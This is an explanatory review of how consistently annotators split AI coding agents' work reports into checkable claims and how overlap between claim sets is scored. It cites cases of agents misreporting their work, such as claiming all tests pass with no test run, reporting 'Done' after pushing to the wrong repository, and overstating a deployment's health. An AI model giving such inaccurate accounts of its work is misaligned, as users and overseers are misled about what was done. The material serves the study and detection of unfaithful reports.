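# How Consistently People Split AI Agents' Reports into Checkable Claims

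## What annotators do when they split an agent's report

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools to edit files, run commands, query databases or send emails. When it stops, it usually writes its user a short message, called the agent report, about what it did and what resulted. Developers often use this report to decide whether to accept the work, but it is not always accurate. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of its 435 annotated reports.

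That figure is about verdicts, which annotators can reach only after someone has decided what the claims are. A four-sentence message might hold four claims or ten, depending on who splits it. Agreement at this step means how closely two people's lists of claims match when they read the same report. No study seems to have compared the lists that several people produce when they independently split the same agent reports. The available evidence comes mostly from people splitting other kinds of text, or from later stages of annotation.

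### The report, the log and the environment state

A checker can compare an agent's report with two other sources, the log and the environment state. The software around the agent writes the log, which records the agent's tool calls and their outputs as the calls happen. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) bases its study of coding agents on the fact that an agent writes its report but not its log. The environment state is the actual condition of the files, databases or services that the agent worked on.

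The environment state and the log hold different evidence. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode in which a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a report on a house fund. The agent logs 51 events and replies "Done—report updated". The saved report lists $1,147 for Amazon purchases, but the account data that the agent retrieved shows $1,832.48. The first number is in the environment state and the second is only in the log, so a checker needs both to notice the mismatch. Many actions leave no trace in the final state, so a checker also needs the log to find out, for instance, whether the agent consulted the user's Chase account before it reported the total.

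Agents heavily compress their work when they report it. In the real coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the median session had 59 tool calls and the median report contained four claims (counted by a language model).

### What counts as one claim

An atomic claim is a statement that a checker can judge on its own and that has no benefit from being split further. An annotator's claim set is all the atomic claims that the annotator takes from one text.

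Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, give a more demanding definition. Their annotators split 500 Chinese answers to open-ended questions into 4,956 claims. An atomic claim, for them, is an indivisible minimal fact which describes either a property of an individual or a relation between individuals, and it should have four properties:

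- Indivisibility: nobody can break it into simpler claims without losing meaning.
- Semantic integrity: it carries enough information to stay faithful to the original and to rule out ambiguity.
- Verifiability: it states a fact worth checking, as opposed to common knowledge or an opinion.
- Context independence: a reader can judge it without the sentences around it.

The language of properties and relations goes back to Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, which Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) had already used in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* to split 21 example sentences by hand as a guide for language models. Other methods that also aim at individual facts split text much less finely. When Wanner and colleagues ran six automatic methods over the same machine-written biographies, the average number of claims per biography that the source sentences supported ranged from 20.0 to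 42.3, depending on the method. People might vary less than these methods did.

Part of the trouble is that a claim can always be split further. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". The sentence obviously contains two claims, one per state, but someone could keep splitting to get "California has implemented a ban" and then "California exists". They concluded that atomicity was not a useful measure of quality and left it out of their evaluation.

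Other papers decide how finely to split text by what the claims will be used for. The extraction instructions in *PACE* (2026), a paper on hidden conflicts in user requests, define "atomic" as one unit of knowledge worth storing, not the shortest possible fragment. *MedSNIP* (2026), a paper on checking medical text, splits different kinds of text differently. A consumer-health sentence listing drowsiness, dizziness and confusion as side effects becomes three claims, whereas a sentence in a clinical vignette normally stays whole, even if it contains a chain of causes. Rules like these could well make two annotators agree, but the agreement would come from following the same convention, and a different convention would have worked about as well.

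The four properties also conflict with each other. Context independence requires adding words, and those words bring in further facts. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, use the claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships. With only the name, a checker may find evidence about some other Ann Jansson, so the claim is "too atomic". Calling her "Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer" solves that. But if the claim also includes her birth date and club, it fails whenever a source omits the birth date, even if the source supports the part about the medal.

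Qualified statements are hard to turn into claims that are both verifiable and faithful to the report. If an agent writes that a plugin "should" start, an annotator can delete "should", which makes the claim easy to test but stronger than what the agent wrote. If the annotator keeps the word, it is unclear what would refute the claim.

### One report, two claim sets

Suppose a coding agent finishes with this report:

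> I fixed the login bug in auth.py and added 3 tests. All 41 tests pass. I did not touch the config.

Annotator A finds five claims in it and annotator B finds six.

| Words in the report | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| I fixed the login bug in auth.py | auth.py was changed; the change fixes the login bug | the login bug was fixed in auth.py |
| and added 3 tests | 3 tests were added | 3 tests were added |
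| All 41 tests pass | all 41 tests pass | the test suite was run; the suite has 41 tests; all 41 tests pass |
| I did not touch the config | the config was not changed | the config was not changed |

Both are reasonable readings, and they differ in several ways at once.

Granularity is how finely an annotator splits. A separates the edit from its effect while B keeps them together, but B makes more claims about the test results. Neither splits more finely throughout, so comparing their totals (five against six) would hide most of the difference.

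Implied content is what a reader infers from a text that doesn't state it. The agent never wrote that it ran the tests, but B infers this because the agent could hardly know the result otherwise. "The suite has 41 tests" is closer to what the report states and could just as well be classed as a difference in granularity, since the boundary is not sharp. *PACE* tells its extractor to leave implications out. Metropolitansky and Larson's extraction method allows inferred context in a claim but puts it in brackets, because inferred words are less reliable than explicit ones.

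Two annotators who have the same assertion in mind can still word it differently. "The config was not changed" and "the agent left the config alone" differ only in wording. A's "the change fixes the login bug" and B's "the login bug was fixed in auth.py" are a less clear case, because B names the file, while A relies on the previous claim to show which change is meant, which strictly breaks context independence. Whether those two count as the same claim depends on the matching rule, which is the rule for when a claim in one set counts as present in another.

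Selection is deciding which parts of a text count as claims. A and B agree on this here, because each takes at least one claim from every sentence. If the agent had added "The code is much cleaner now", one of them might have listed it and the other might have dropped it as opinion. Zhang and colleagues make selection a separate step. Their annotators first sort each sentence as fact, opinion, instruction or other, then split only the facts, which were 2,484 of the 2,907 sentences.

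All four concern what the claims are. Annotators who have the same claim can still disagree about its verdict. Suppose the log shows that the agent ran the tests, saw 41 passes, and then edited auth.py once more. A and B both have the claim "all 41 tests pass". A may mark it supported because the passing run is in the log, and B may mark it unsupported because nobody tested the final version. Label agreement is agreement on the verdict for a claim that both annotators share. A study that gives every annotator the same list of claims can measure only label agreement.

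Conversely, A and B can agree on every fact and still end up with different counts of true and false claims. If the agent did edit auth.py but the login bug is still there, A records one true claim and one false claim for the first half of that sentence, while B records only one false claim.

### What is particular to agent reports

Most work on claim splitting uses biographies or answers to questions, which make claims about the world at large, whereas an agent's report is about its own work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich distinguish three types of claim in such reports. An action claim is about something the agent did ("3 tests were added"), an outcome claim is about a result ("all 41 tests pass"), and a non-action claim is about something the agent refrained from doing ("the config was not changed"). A language model extracted and classified the claims in their corpus, labeling 62.7% as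 action, 32.0% as outcome and 5.3% as non-action. These shares are rough, because the counts by type add up to slightly less than the stated total of 20,641 claims, and the paper reports hand checks of the extracted plans and the verdicts but not of how the model split and classified the reports.

The types matter for splitting because they call for different evidence. A checker can confirm from the log that the agent edited auth.py, but can rarely confirm from the log alone that the login bug is gone, which requires testing the login. B's claim "the login bug was fixed in auth.py" combines an action and an outcome, so a checker who finds the edit in the log may be tempted to approve the whole claim. This is a practical argument for A's finer split that doesn't depend on a theory of atomic facts.

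The same consideration favours B on the test results. One agent in the corpus reported "All tests pass" when its log contained only file reads and text searches over test files, with no call to a test runner. An annotator with B's habits would have listed "the test suite was run", which can be checked directly against the log, while one with A's habits would have listed only the outcome and had to notice the missing run unprompted.

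Checking a non-action claim requires a complete record. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich count such a claim as supported if no log entry touches the named target. This works only if the log would have shown the contact. If a script rewrote the config and the command didn't name the file, the claim would wrongly count as supported. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026), which discusses the claims companies make about their agents, makes the general point that showing something is missing requires a record that is complete for the period in question.

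Annotators also have to decide the scope of each claim. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request that the user cared about (a proposed set of changes awaiting acceptance) had not changed. An annotator could split "Done" into one claim, "the task is complete", or go back to the user's request and write a claim for each thing the user had asked for. Zhao and colleagues recommend stating the scope before anyone looks at evidence. In their example, "A person approves every external email" becomes a claim about emails with attachments, sent in March, under version 3 of one policy. The new claim is checkable but narrower than what the company had said. Giving "Done" a definite scope also makes it checkable but narrower, and a second annotator may well choose a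 different scope.

Guidelines written for other texts handle hedges in agents' reports badly. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent tested a plugin in isolation against a mock client and told the user that it "should start normally", but it hung when the user tried it. Yang and colleagues treat the assurance as a misleading claim. Annotators following Metropolitansky and Larson's guidelines, which exclude speculation, might not have listed it. The extraction prompt in *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on maintaining technical documentation, covers diagnostic claims such as "the root cause is X" and excludes hedges such as "possibly", so it is unclear whether "the root cause is possibly X" should be extracted.

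The guidelines of Metropolitansky and Larson also exclude sentences in which a chatbot says that its search results gave no indication of something. That seems sensible for a chatbot's answer. But when a coding agent writes that it searched the repository and found no other uses of a function, the user may delete the function as a result, and the log can show whether the search took place.

Finally, the thing described can change. One agent told its user that a fix was "already on that PR", but the pull request had merged over an hour before the fix existed. Another reported production "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of an older version. Yang and colleagues therefore merge repeated statements only if they make the same assertion about the same state. In the login example, "all 41 tests passed when the agent ran them" and "all 41 tests pass on the delivered code" are separate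 claims, because the first can be true and the second false if the agent edited the code after the test run.

### Why agreement matters

There are too many reports for people to split by hand, so the usual plan is to have a language model split them and to score its claims against human claim sets. Zhang and colleagues did this for their Chinese answers. Their best system was a small 2024 model fine-tuned on the task. Its F1 (a score for the overlap between two sets) was 41 out of 100 when a claim had to match the human one exactly, and 66 when close similarity was enough.

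A score of 66 is hard to judge without knowing what a second person would have scored. If two trained annotators score 95 against each other, the model is well below human agreement. If they score 70, the model is nearly as close to the reference as another person would be, and most of the remaining gap comes from legitimate choices about how to split the report. If A's list were the reference and only exact matches counted, an extractor that reproduced B's list exactly would have three of its six claims marked wrong, even though B made no mistake.

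## Measuring the overlap between two claim sets

To measure how much annotators A and B agree about the login report, someone has to compare each of A's five claims with each of B's six, which makes 30 pairs. A matching rule determines which pairs match, and the score is calculated from the matches. The rule is the harder part, but this section starts with the calculation because it is short and causes some confusion of its own.

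### From matches to a score

Suppose the rule matches two claims only if they mean the same thing, and each claim can have at most one match. Three pairs match: "3 tests were added", "all 41 tests pass" and "the config was not changged". If A's set is the reference, precision is the matched share of B's set (3/6) and recall is the matched share of A's set (3/5). F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.55. Jaccard similarity is the 3 matches divided by the 8 distinct claims in the two sets (5 + 6 − 3), or 0.38.

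For sets of $a$ and $b$ claims with $m$ matches, the general formulas are

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{a+b}, \qquad J = \frac{m}{a+b-m}.$$

Since $1+J = (a+b)/(a+b-m)$, dividing $2J$ by $1+J$ leaves $2m/(a+b)$. So under one-to-one matching $F_1 = 2J/(1+J)$, and reporting both scores adds no information. *ClaimPT* (Campos, Sequeira and colleagues, 2026) reports both for two annotators who marked claims in Portuguese news articles. For the passages marked as claims, F1 was 0.50 and Jaccard similarity was 34%, and all six pairs of scores in the paper fit the formula. These scores measure agreement on which passages to mark, with a tolerance of four characters at the edges, and the annotators didn't split the passages into atomic claims. Someone who saw "34% agreement" in one paper and "F1 of 0.50" in another could easily think that the second pair of annotators had agreed more.

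The formula holds for one set of counts but generally fails for averages. If A and B agree completely on one report and not at all on another, their mean Jaccard similarity and mean F1 are both 0.5, whereas the formula would convert a Jaccard similarity of 0.5 to an F1 of 0.67.

How scores are averaged matters for agent reports because many are very short. Suppose two annotators disagree about the only claim in a one-word report, then match 18 of 20 claims in a long one. The mean of the two F1 scores is 0.45, but pooling the counts first gives 0.86. Both are legitimate, but the mean measures agreement on a typical report, while the pooled score measures agreement on a typical claim.

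F1 is the same whichever annotator serves as the reference, because swapping them only swaps precision and recall. It can also be computed without counting the claims that both annotators left out, which nobody could count in free text. The lack of that count is a problem for chance-corrected measures such as kappa and alpha.

### Deciding what counts as a match

The simplest rule matches two claims only if their text is identical. It also gives three matches for A and B, but only because they worded those three claims identically. If A had worded one of them as "the agent left the config alone", there would be two matches and F1 would be 0.36.

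Token-overlap rules count shared words instead. *PropSegmEnt* (2022), a collection of sentences with their propositions marked, counts two propositions as a match when the Jaccard similarity of their words reaches 0.8. *PubMedCausal* (2026), which covers statements of cause and effect in biomedical texts, divides twice the number of shared words by the sum of the two lengths. These are the same Jaccard and F1 formulas used to compare claim sets, applied to words, so readers may need to check whether a paper's "Jaccard" compares words or claims.

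Word overlap works reasonably well when annotators mark passages in the original text, since they mostly differ about where a passage starts and stops, but it works badly when they reword the claims. "The config was not changed" and "the agent left the config alone" have similar meanings but share only two of eight distinct words, for a score of 0.25. "The config was not changed" and "the config was changed" contradict each other but share four of five, for a score of 0.8, which is the *PropSegmEnt* threshold.

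Embedding rules handle paraphrase better. A language model turns each claim into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and claims with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how close two lists are, with a maximum of 1. *PaperTrail* (2026), a tool for checking answers about scholarly papers, counts two claims as matching when their similarity is above 0.9.

Unfortunately, contradictions also get high similarity. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment*, built 600 pairs of claims from Wikipedia biographies, with 100 pairs for each of six relations. Two embedding models gave these average similarities:

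| Relation between the two claims | BGE-large | MPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Same content | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| One adds detail to the other | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Each adds detail that the other lacks | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Contradiction | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Different facts | 0.51 | 0.36 |

The second row covers two of the six relations because either claim can have more detail. A threshold low enough to accept a typical pair in which each claim adds detail the other lacks also accepts a typical contradiction. This is a serious weakness for agent reports, where the only question may be whether the agent changed the config.

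Entailment rules match claims by logic instead of resemblance. One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "All 41 tests pass" entails "the suite has 41 tests", but not the other way round. A two-way rule requires each claim to entail the other, so both must assert the same thing, while a one-way rule also accepts a claim that says less than the other. Under a one-way rule, an annotator who writes "tests were added" loses no precision against "3 tests were added", because her claim follows from the other one, but she loses recall because her claim doesn't entail that there were 3.

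Entailment by the other annotator's claims is easy to confuse with entailment by the original text. *Scalable and Domain-General Abstractive Proposition Segmentation* (2024) defines a separate set of scores for each. Scores against the text can catch invented or missing claims, but they would be useless for measuring agreement. A's and B's sets both follow from the login report (assuming tests that pass must have run) and both cover it, so both would score close to perfect even though they share only three claims.

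The remaining option is for a person or a language model to judge each pair. *FactReview* (2026), a system that checks the claims in scientific papers, tests whether two statements express the same proposition under the same conditions. A result under narrower conditions doesn't match a broader claim if the omitted conditions could change whether the claim is true. Applied to agent reports, this rule would treat "all 41 tests passed when the agent ran them" and "all 41 tests pass on the delivered code" as different claims, while an embedding rule would probably merge them.

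The number of pairs to judge is the product of the two set sizes, so two sets of 40 claims make 1,600 pairs. To reduce this work, *FactReview* uses semantic similarity to pick candidate pairs and judges only those, so it misses any true match that the first step drops.

Judges also need to know how much context they may use. A's "the change fixes the login bug" doesn't name a file, so on its own it is less specific than B's "the login bug was fixed in auth.py". If the judge may look up which change A meant, the two match, and F1 rises from 0.55 to 0.73. That one decision moves the score by 0.18, and reports this short will often produce a similar pair.

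### One partner or any counterpart

Besides choosing a matching rule, a scorer must decide whether several claims may share a counterpart. One-to-one matching forbids this, but the order in which claims are paired can then affect the number of matches. If claim W matches only Y, and X matches both Y and Z, pairing X with Y first leaves W unmatched, while pairing W with Y and X with Z matches both. *FactReview* finds the largest possible number of pairs and uses total similarity to break ties. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. It then computes a "soft" F1 that depends on how similar the paired passages are.

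Existence-based matching counts a claim as matched if it has at least one counterpart in the other set. *PaperTrail* scores its extractor this way, and Song and colleagues use the method to compare human annotators. The two sets can then have different numbers of matched claims, so there is no single $m$, and the formula connecting F1 and Jaccard no longer applies.

The table gives the result for A and B under four combinations. The first three treat each claim on its own, and all four assume that "pass" implies somebody ran the tests.

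| When a claim counts as matched | B's claims matched | A's claims matched | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has its own partner that asserts the same thing | 3 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0.55 |
| It has its own partner, and either one entails the other | 4 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 0.73 |
| Any single claim in the other set entails it | 5 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 0.91 |
| The whole other set, taken together, entails it | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 |

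If one-way entailment counts as a match and each claim can have only one partner, B's "the login bug was fixed in auth.py" matches one of A's two claims about auth.py, and A's other claim is left unmatched. If claims can share a partner, both of A's claims match. B's "the test suite was run" and "the suite has 41 tests" also match, since both follow from A's "all 41 tests pass". The only claim still unsupported is B's login bug claim, which follows from A's two auth.py claims together but from neither alone, because one names the file and the other mentions the bug. If B's claims are checked against A's whole set, every claim matches.

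A scorer who doesn't accept that "pass" implies a run would lower the 0.91 to 0.80 and the 1.00 to 0.91. Neither annotator left out anything the agent asserted, so the entire gap between 0.55 and 1.00 comes from how they split the report, what they inferred, and how the scorer treats both.

The whole-set score comes closest to measuring whether two people noticed the same assertions. The strict score is more relevant to whether they would report the same share of false claims, because that share depends on how many claims each of them counts.

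### What the scores hide

One-to-one matching treats a difference in granularity as a difference in content. Existence-based matching doesn't fully fix this if it requires near-identical meaning. *PaperTrail* warns that its measured precision is probably too low, because its extractor splits text more finely than the reference sets do and some valid claims have no match.

The whole-set rule has the opposite problem because it ignores granularity. An annotator would score 1.00 against A by copying out the login report as one long claim. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) applies a related test to models that split text, merging a model's claims and checking whether together they entail the original. Huang points out that a model could do well on this test by returning the original unsplit, and adds a third score that would be zero in that case.

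Song and colleagues use a compromise when they score models. A claim that matches several claims in the other set gets only a fraction of the credit, such as half for two matches or a third for three. If any two claims with shared content count as a match, every claim of A's and B's has a counterpart, so ordinary existence-based F1 is 1.00. With divided credit, B's claim about the login bug gets 1/2, A's "all 41 tests pass" gets 1/3, and F1 falls to 0.89. The size of that penalty seems sensible, though the method includes no justification for deducting exactly two thirds of the credit for a three-way split.

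Duplicates also affect the two methods differently. If B had added "no test in the suite fails", existence-based F1 would rise from 0.91 to 0.92, because the duplicate matches the same claim as the original. Strict one-to-one F1 would fall from 0.55 to 0.50. *FactReview* avoids the issue by merging duplicates before matching, but that requires a definition of a duplicate. Huang groups two claims if either entails the other. That definition would merge B's three claims about the tests into one and lose "the test suite was run", the claim a checker can most easily look up in the log.

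Some agreement scores leave out claims that only one annotator found. *PubMedCausal* reports agreement of 0.92 on the wording of causes and 0.85 on the wording of effects, both averaged over pairs already matched one to one. These scores measure how closely two annotators mark the same relation once both have found it. Under the strict rule, A and B would score 1.00 on such an average, even though five of their eleven claims are unmatched. *PubMedCausal* reports detection separately (annotators agreed 90% of the time on whether there was a causal relation), but the 0.92 would be misleading on its own.

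Finally, the matcher makes mistakes, and *FactReview* is unusual in measuring them. In its audit of 600 candidate pairs, 96.4% of accepted matches were correct, and the matcher found 94.1% of the true matches. False matches partly offset missed ones in the total, so if the audited pairs are typical, the matcher reports about 98 matches for every 100 real ones.

Other matchers err mostly in one direction, accepting too many matches or too few. Huang tested several ready-made entailment models on claims from Wikipedia summaries. One found 99% of the true entailments, but about one in six of those it accepted was wrong. Another was wrong in only 2% of the cases it accepted but missed 9% of the true ones. The first model would therefore give a higher overlap score than the second for the same two claim sets. Huang's own model, fine-tuned for the task, was right 99% of the time on the Wikipedia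 claims but only 72% on MultiNLI, a standard entailment test where most of the ready-made models scored above 92%. A matcher that does well on encyclopedia text may do much worse on claims about pull requests and test runs, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Small error rates also add up across comparisons. The classifier that Song and colleagues chose recognised 98 of 100 unrelated pairs as unrelated. If a matcher wrongly accepts 2% of unrelated pairs, and its errors are independent, a claim with no true counterpart in a set of ten still has an 18% chance of being matched. These false matches particularly inflate existence-based scores, which count a claim as matched if it has any counterpart, even one already matched to another claim.

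The matching rule also makes a large difference on real annotations. For English biography sentences, where annotators had corrected machine drafts, Song and colleagues got an F1 of 99 out of 100 when partial matches counted and 80 when they didn't.

### The CREDENCE case against token overlap

Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, argue that claim sets shouldn't be compared by word overlap. They compare language models' claims with reference sets, so their figures don't measure agreement between people, but the argument would apply to that too.

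The replacement, Semantic-F1, finds each claim's highest cosine similarity to any claim in the other set. The average of these maxima is precision in one direction and recall in the other. It uses no similarity threshold, and several claims can match the same counterpart. Averaged over four language models, Semantic-F1 was 0.89 on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, compared with 0.62 for a score based mainly on word overlap. On news text the figures were 0.83 and 0.51.

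They attribute the gap largely to pronouns. A Wikipedia editor who splits a sentence often starts the second half with "she", while a model writes out the name. In their example, the reference is "She has been a member of the Riksdag since 1998" and the model's claim is "Karin Enström is a member of the Riksdag since 1998". Semantic-F1 for this pair is 0.91, and the reported overlap score is 0.

That zero is odd, because the sentences share seven of thirteen distinct words, which gives a plain Jaccard similarity of 0.54. A threshold such as 0.8 would make this a non-match, but Tran and colleagues describe their overlap score as having a threshold of zero. They are right that word overlap mishandles paraphrase, as the two ways of saying that the agent left the config alone show, but this example exaggerates the problem.

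A bigger difficulty is that producing higher scores doesn't make a measure better. *CREDENCE* says that Semantic-F1 "outperforms" the overlap score because its values are higher, but by that standard a measure that always returned 1 would be better than both. Cosine similarities tend to be high even between claims about different facts, for which Song and colleagues found an average of 0.51 using the same embedding model. A program that only divides text into sentences scores 0.81 on all three *CREDENCE* benchmarks, even though more than half of its "claims" still contain several assertions. On news text it narrowly beats Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.814 against 0.811), but a set of rules produced the references there, so the comparison is weak evidence about Gemini.

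Semantic-F1 scores also depend on the embedding model. Tran and colleagues recomputed 35,200 scores with two alternative models. Scores averaged 3.8 points lower with one and 5.3 points higher with the other, but the ranking of the language models hardly changed. So Semantic-F1 may be fine for deciding which of two systems is closer to a reference, but it can't support a statement like "annotators agreed at 0.85", because much of the 0.85 may come from the embedding model.

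They reject one-to-one matching because it penalizes legitimate splitting. If the reference has two clauses and a model splits them into five good claims, three of the five get no credit. In their comparison, one-to-one matching lowered Gemini's score by less than 0.01 on compound sentences in the style of social media, because its splits closely followed the references. On 100 Wikipedia sentences, it lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.57, and two of the other models swapped ranks. The objection is fair when the goal is to judge whether a model covered the content. But the size of the drop is useful for measuring agreement between annotators, since it roughly indicates how much their granularity differs.

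Tran and colleagues also had five annotators compare two models' claim sets for the same input and choose the one that was more faithful and more useful for fact-checking. Over 82 such comparisons, the majority agreed with Semantic-F1 in 45 and with the overlap score in 34, with 3 ties. The researchers acknowledge that a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.22). The test used only cases where the two scores disagreed, so it doesn't measure how often either is right overall. The annotators also judged which claim set they preferred, not whether the two sets contained the same claims. A test of a matching rule would have people judge pairs of claims, as in the *FactReview* audit.

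### What a paper has to state

To make an F1 score on claim sets interpretable, a paper must report what text the annotators read, whether they selected passages or split them, and whether they started from a machine draft. It must also give the matching rule, including how the rule treats implied content, context and scope, and any embedding model and threshold used. Readers also need to know whether several claims could match the same counterpart, whether unmatched claims stayed in the calculation, whether the scorer merged duplicates, and whether the final figure is pooled or averaged. If a model did the matching, the paper should report its error rate on similar claims alongside the score.

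Publishing the two claim sets would give readers much of what they need, because anyone could then measure the overlap with a different rule. If the sets aren't published, a reader can still recompute the strict scores from the size of each set and the number of matches. Reporting a strict score and a loose one together, as Song and colleagues do, would also help.

*Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* (2026) reports a pairwise F1 of 0.93 for extracting statements from health videos and an "agreement" of 0.92 for splitting those statements into atomic claims. These nearly equal scores are comparable only if "agreement" was also calculated as pairwise F1, which the label alone doesn't establish.

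*Can AI Validate Science?* (2025) is less clear about which measure it used. Two annotators marked claims and evidence in each of 30 scientific papers. The method section describes an F1 computed with each annotator as the reference in turn and then averaged, which is unnecessary but harmless. However, the paper reports the results as κ = 0.66 for claims and κ = 0.30 for evidence, and grades them "substantial" and "fair", the usual labels for kappa values. If 0.66 is an F1 and the annotators marked equally many claims, about two thirds of their claims matched. If it is a kappa, their agreement was about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect.

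## Correcting for chance when the units are not fixed

F1 and Jaccard similarity do not correct for chance agreement. That may not matter much when two people write out claims in their own words, but it matters a lot when they sort items into a few categories. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an example of dialogues in which 95% of utterances are statements and 5% are requests for information. Two annotators who label at random in those proportions will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the utterances, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. Tang and colleagues, in a study covered later, report only percent agreement, which is hard to interpret unless the reader knows how common each label was.

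### Kappa and alpha

Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that two annotators actually reached:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}.$$

$A_o$ is the share of items that both annotators gave the same label. $A_e$ is the share expected if each annotator kept their own label proportions but assigned the labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. In another of Artstein and Poesio's examples, two annotators agree on 70 of 100 utterances. One labels 30 utterances as statements and the other labels 40. Chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, and kappa is 0.16/0.46, or 0.35.

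Fleiss's kappa, the usual choice for three or more annotators, estimates chance agreement from all annotators' pooled label proportions. Despite its name, it generalizes the older Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa. Pi and Cohen's kappa often differ only slightly (pi is 0.34 in the same example).

Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between labels that different annotators gave to the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between any two labels in the data, whichever items they came from. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. The researcher chooses the distance, so some disagreements can count as worse than others. If all differences count equally, alpha is nearly the same as Fleiss's kappa.

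Both coefficients require the same list of items for every annotator. Verdicts on an agreed list of claims meet this requirement, but free splitting doesn't, because each annotator produces their own list.

### The claims that both annotators left out

Calculating kappa for the login report requires sorting every possible claim into four groups. Under the strict matching rule, $a = 3$ claims are in both sets, $b = 2$ are only in A's and $c = 3$ are only in B's. The fourth number, $d$, counts the claims in neither set. These could include "auth.py exists", "the suite has more than 40 tests" and "the agent can edit files", and the list has no obvious end.

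Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005), in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval*, point out that studies in which people mark phrases usually have this problem and so can't use kappa. The manual for GATE, a toolkit for annotating text, lists marking names as another task where kappa doesn't apply. But Hripcsak and Rothschild found that kappa approaches F1 as the number of joint negatives grows, so an exact count may not be necessary.

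The derivation is short. For the four counts, the kappa formula simplifies to

$$\kappa = \frac{2(ad-bc)}{(a+b)(b+d)+(a+c)(c+d)}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $d$ gives

$$\kappa = \frac{2\left(a-\frac{bc}{d}\right)}{(a+b)\left(\frac{b}{d}+1\right)+(a+c)\left(\frac{c}{d}+1\right)}.$$

As $d$ grows, the three fractions shrink to zero and leave $2a/(2a+b+c)$. Since A has $a+b$ claims and B has $a+c$, this is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of claims, which is F1. For the login report:

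| Claims in neither set | Kappa |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.43 |
| 2 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 |
| No limit | 0.55 |

What A and B each did is the same in every row. Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, shows the same pattern in a larger example with 227 shared positives and 81 that only one rater marked. Kappa is 0.675 with 192 joint negatives and rises towards the F1 of 0.849 as the number of joint negatives increases.

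Kappa reaches F1 only when agreement is perfect. Otherwise it stays below F1 however large $d$ gets, so F1 is a ceiling on kappa.

Pooling the two claim sets and recording which claims each annotator had, as in the first row of the table, gives a fixed list but makes kappa misleading. Every claim in the pool came from at least one annotator, so $d$ is zero and kappa can't be positive. Two annotators who share 90 claims and have 5 unmatched claims each would get a kappa of −0.05.

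Having a language model propose extra candidates avoids the zero, but then kappa depends on how many bad candidates the model adds.

This also makes the puzzle about *Can AI Validate Science?* less important. If its annotators each marked a few sentences out of several hundred, an F1 of 0.66 and a kappa of 0.66 would mean nearly the same thing.

Reporting F1 for free claim sets means assuming that two people almost never write the same claim by chance. That seems right under a strict matching rule but is more doubtful under a loose one, especially for agent reports, because so many of them contain something like "all tests pass". One could check this by matching one person's claims about one report against another person's claims about a different report. If that comparison gave an F1 of 0.3, a score of 0.55 for two people splitting the same report would be much less impressive than it looks.

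### Kappa on sentences or words

Researchers can get a fixed list by using units that exist before anyone annotates, such as sentences. Each annotator then marks whether each sentence contains a claim, and every sentence that both reject counts towards $d$. This measures agreement on which sentences contain claims, but not on how to split those sentences into claims.

Kappa can also fail on short reports. A and B each took a claim from all three sentences of the login report, so observed agreement and chance agreement are both 1, and kappa is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. Suppose the agent had added "The code is much cleaner now", and A had listed it while B dropped it as opinion. They would agree on three of four sentences, but because A listed every sentence, chance agreement would also be 0.75 and kappa would be 0. Pooling many reports helps, but the problem remains if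 nearly every sentence is a claim. In the Chinese answers that Zhang and colleagues annotated, 85% of the sentences were facts, so two annotators choosing at random in that proportion would agree about 75% of the time.

Using words as the units gives more items and captures disagreement about where a passage starts and ends, but the labels of neighboring words aren't independent. An annotator who marks an eleven-word sentence has made one or perhaps two decisions, while a word-level kappa counts eleven. If each word gets one yes-or-no label, the labels also can't show that a passage contains two claims, let alone two claims that use the same words.

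### Alpha for unitizing

Krippendorff developed a version of alpha for tasks in which annotators find the units themselves. It treats the text as a line on which each annotator marks passages, and keeps the form $1 - D_o/D_e$. Two passages that overlap add

$$(s_1-s_2)^2+(e_1-e_2)^2$$

to the disagreement, where $s$ and $e$ are the positions at which each passage starts and ends. A passage that lies entirely in a stretch the other annotator left unmarked adds the square of its length. Expected disagreement is what passages like these would produce if they fell at random places in the text.

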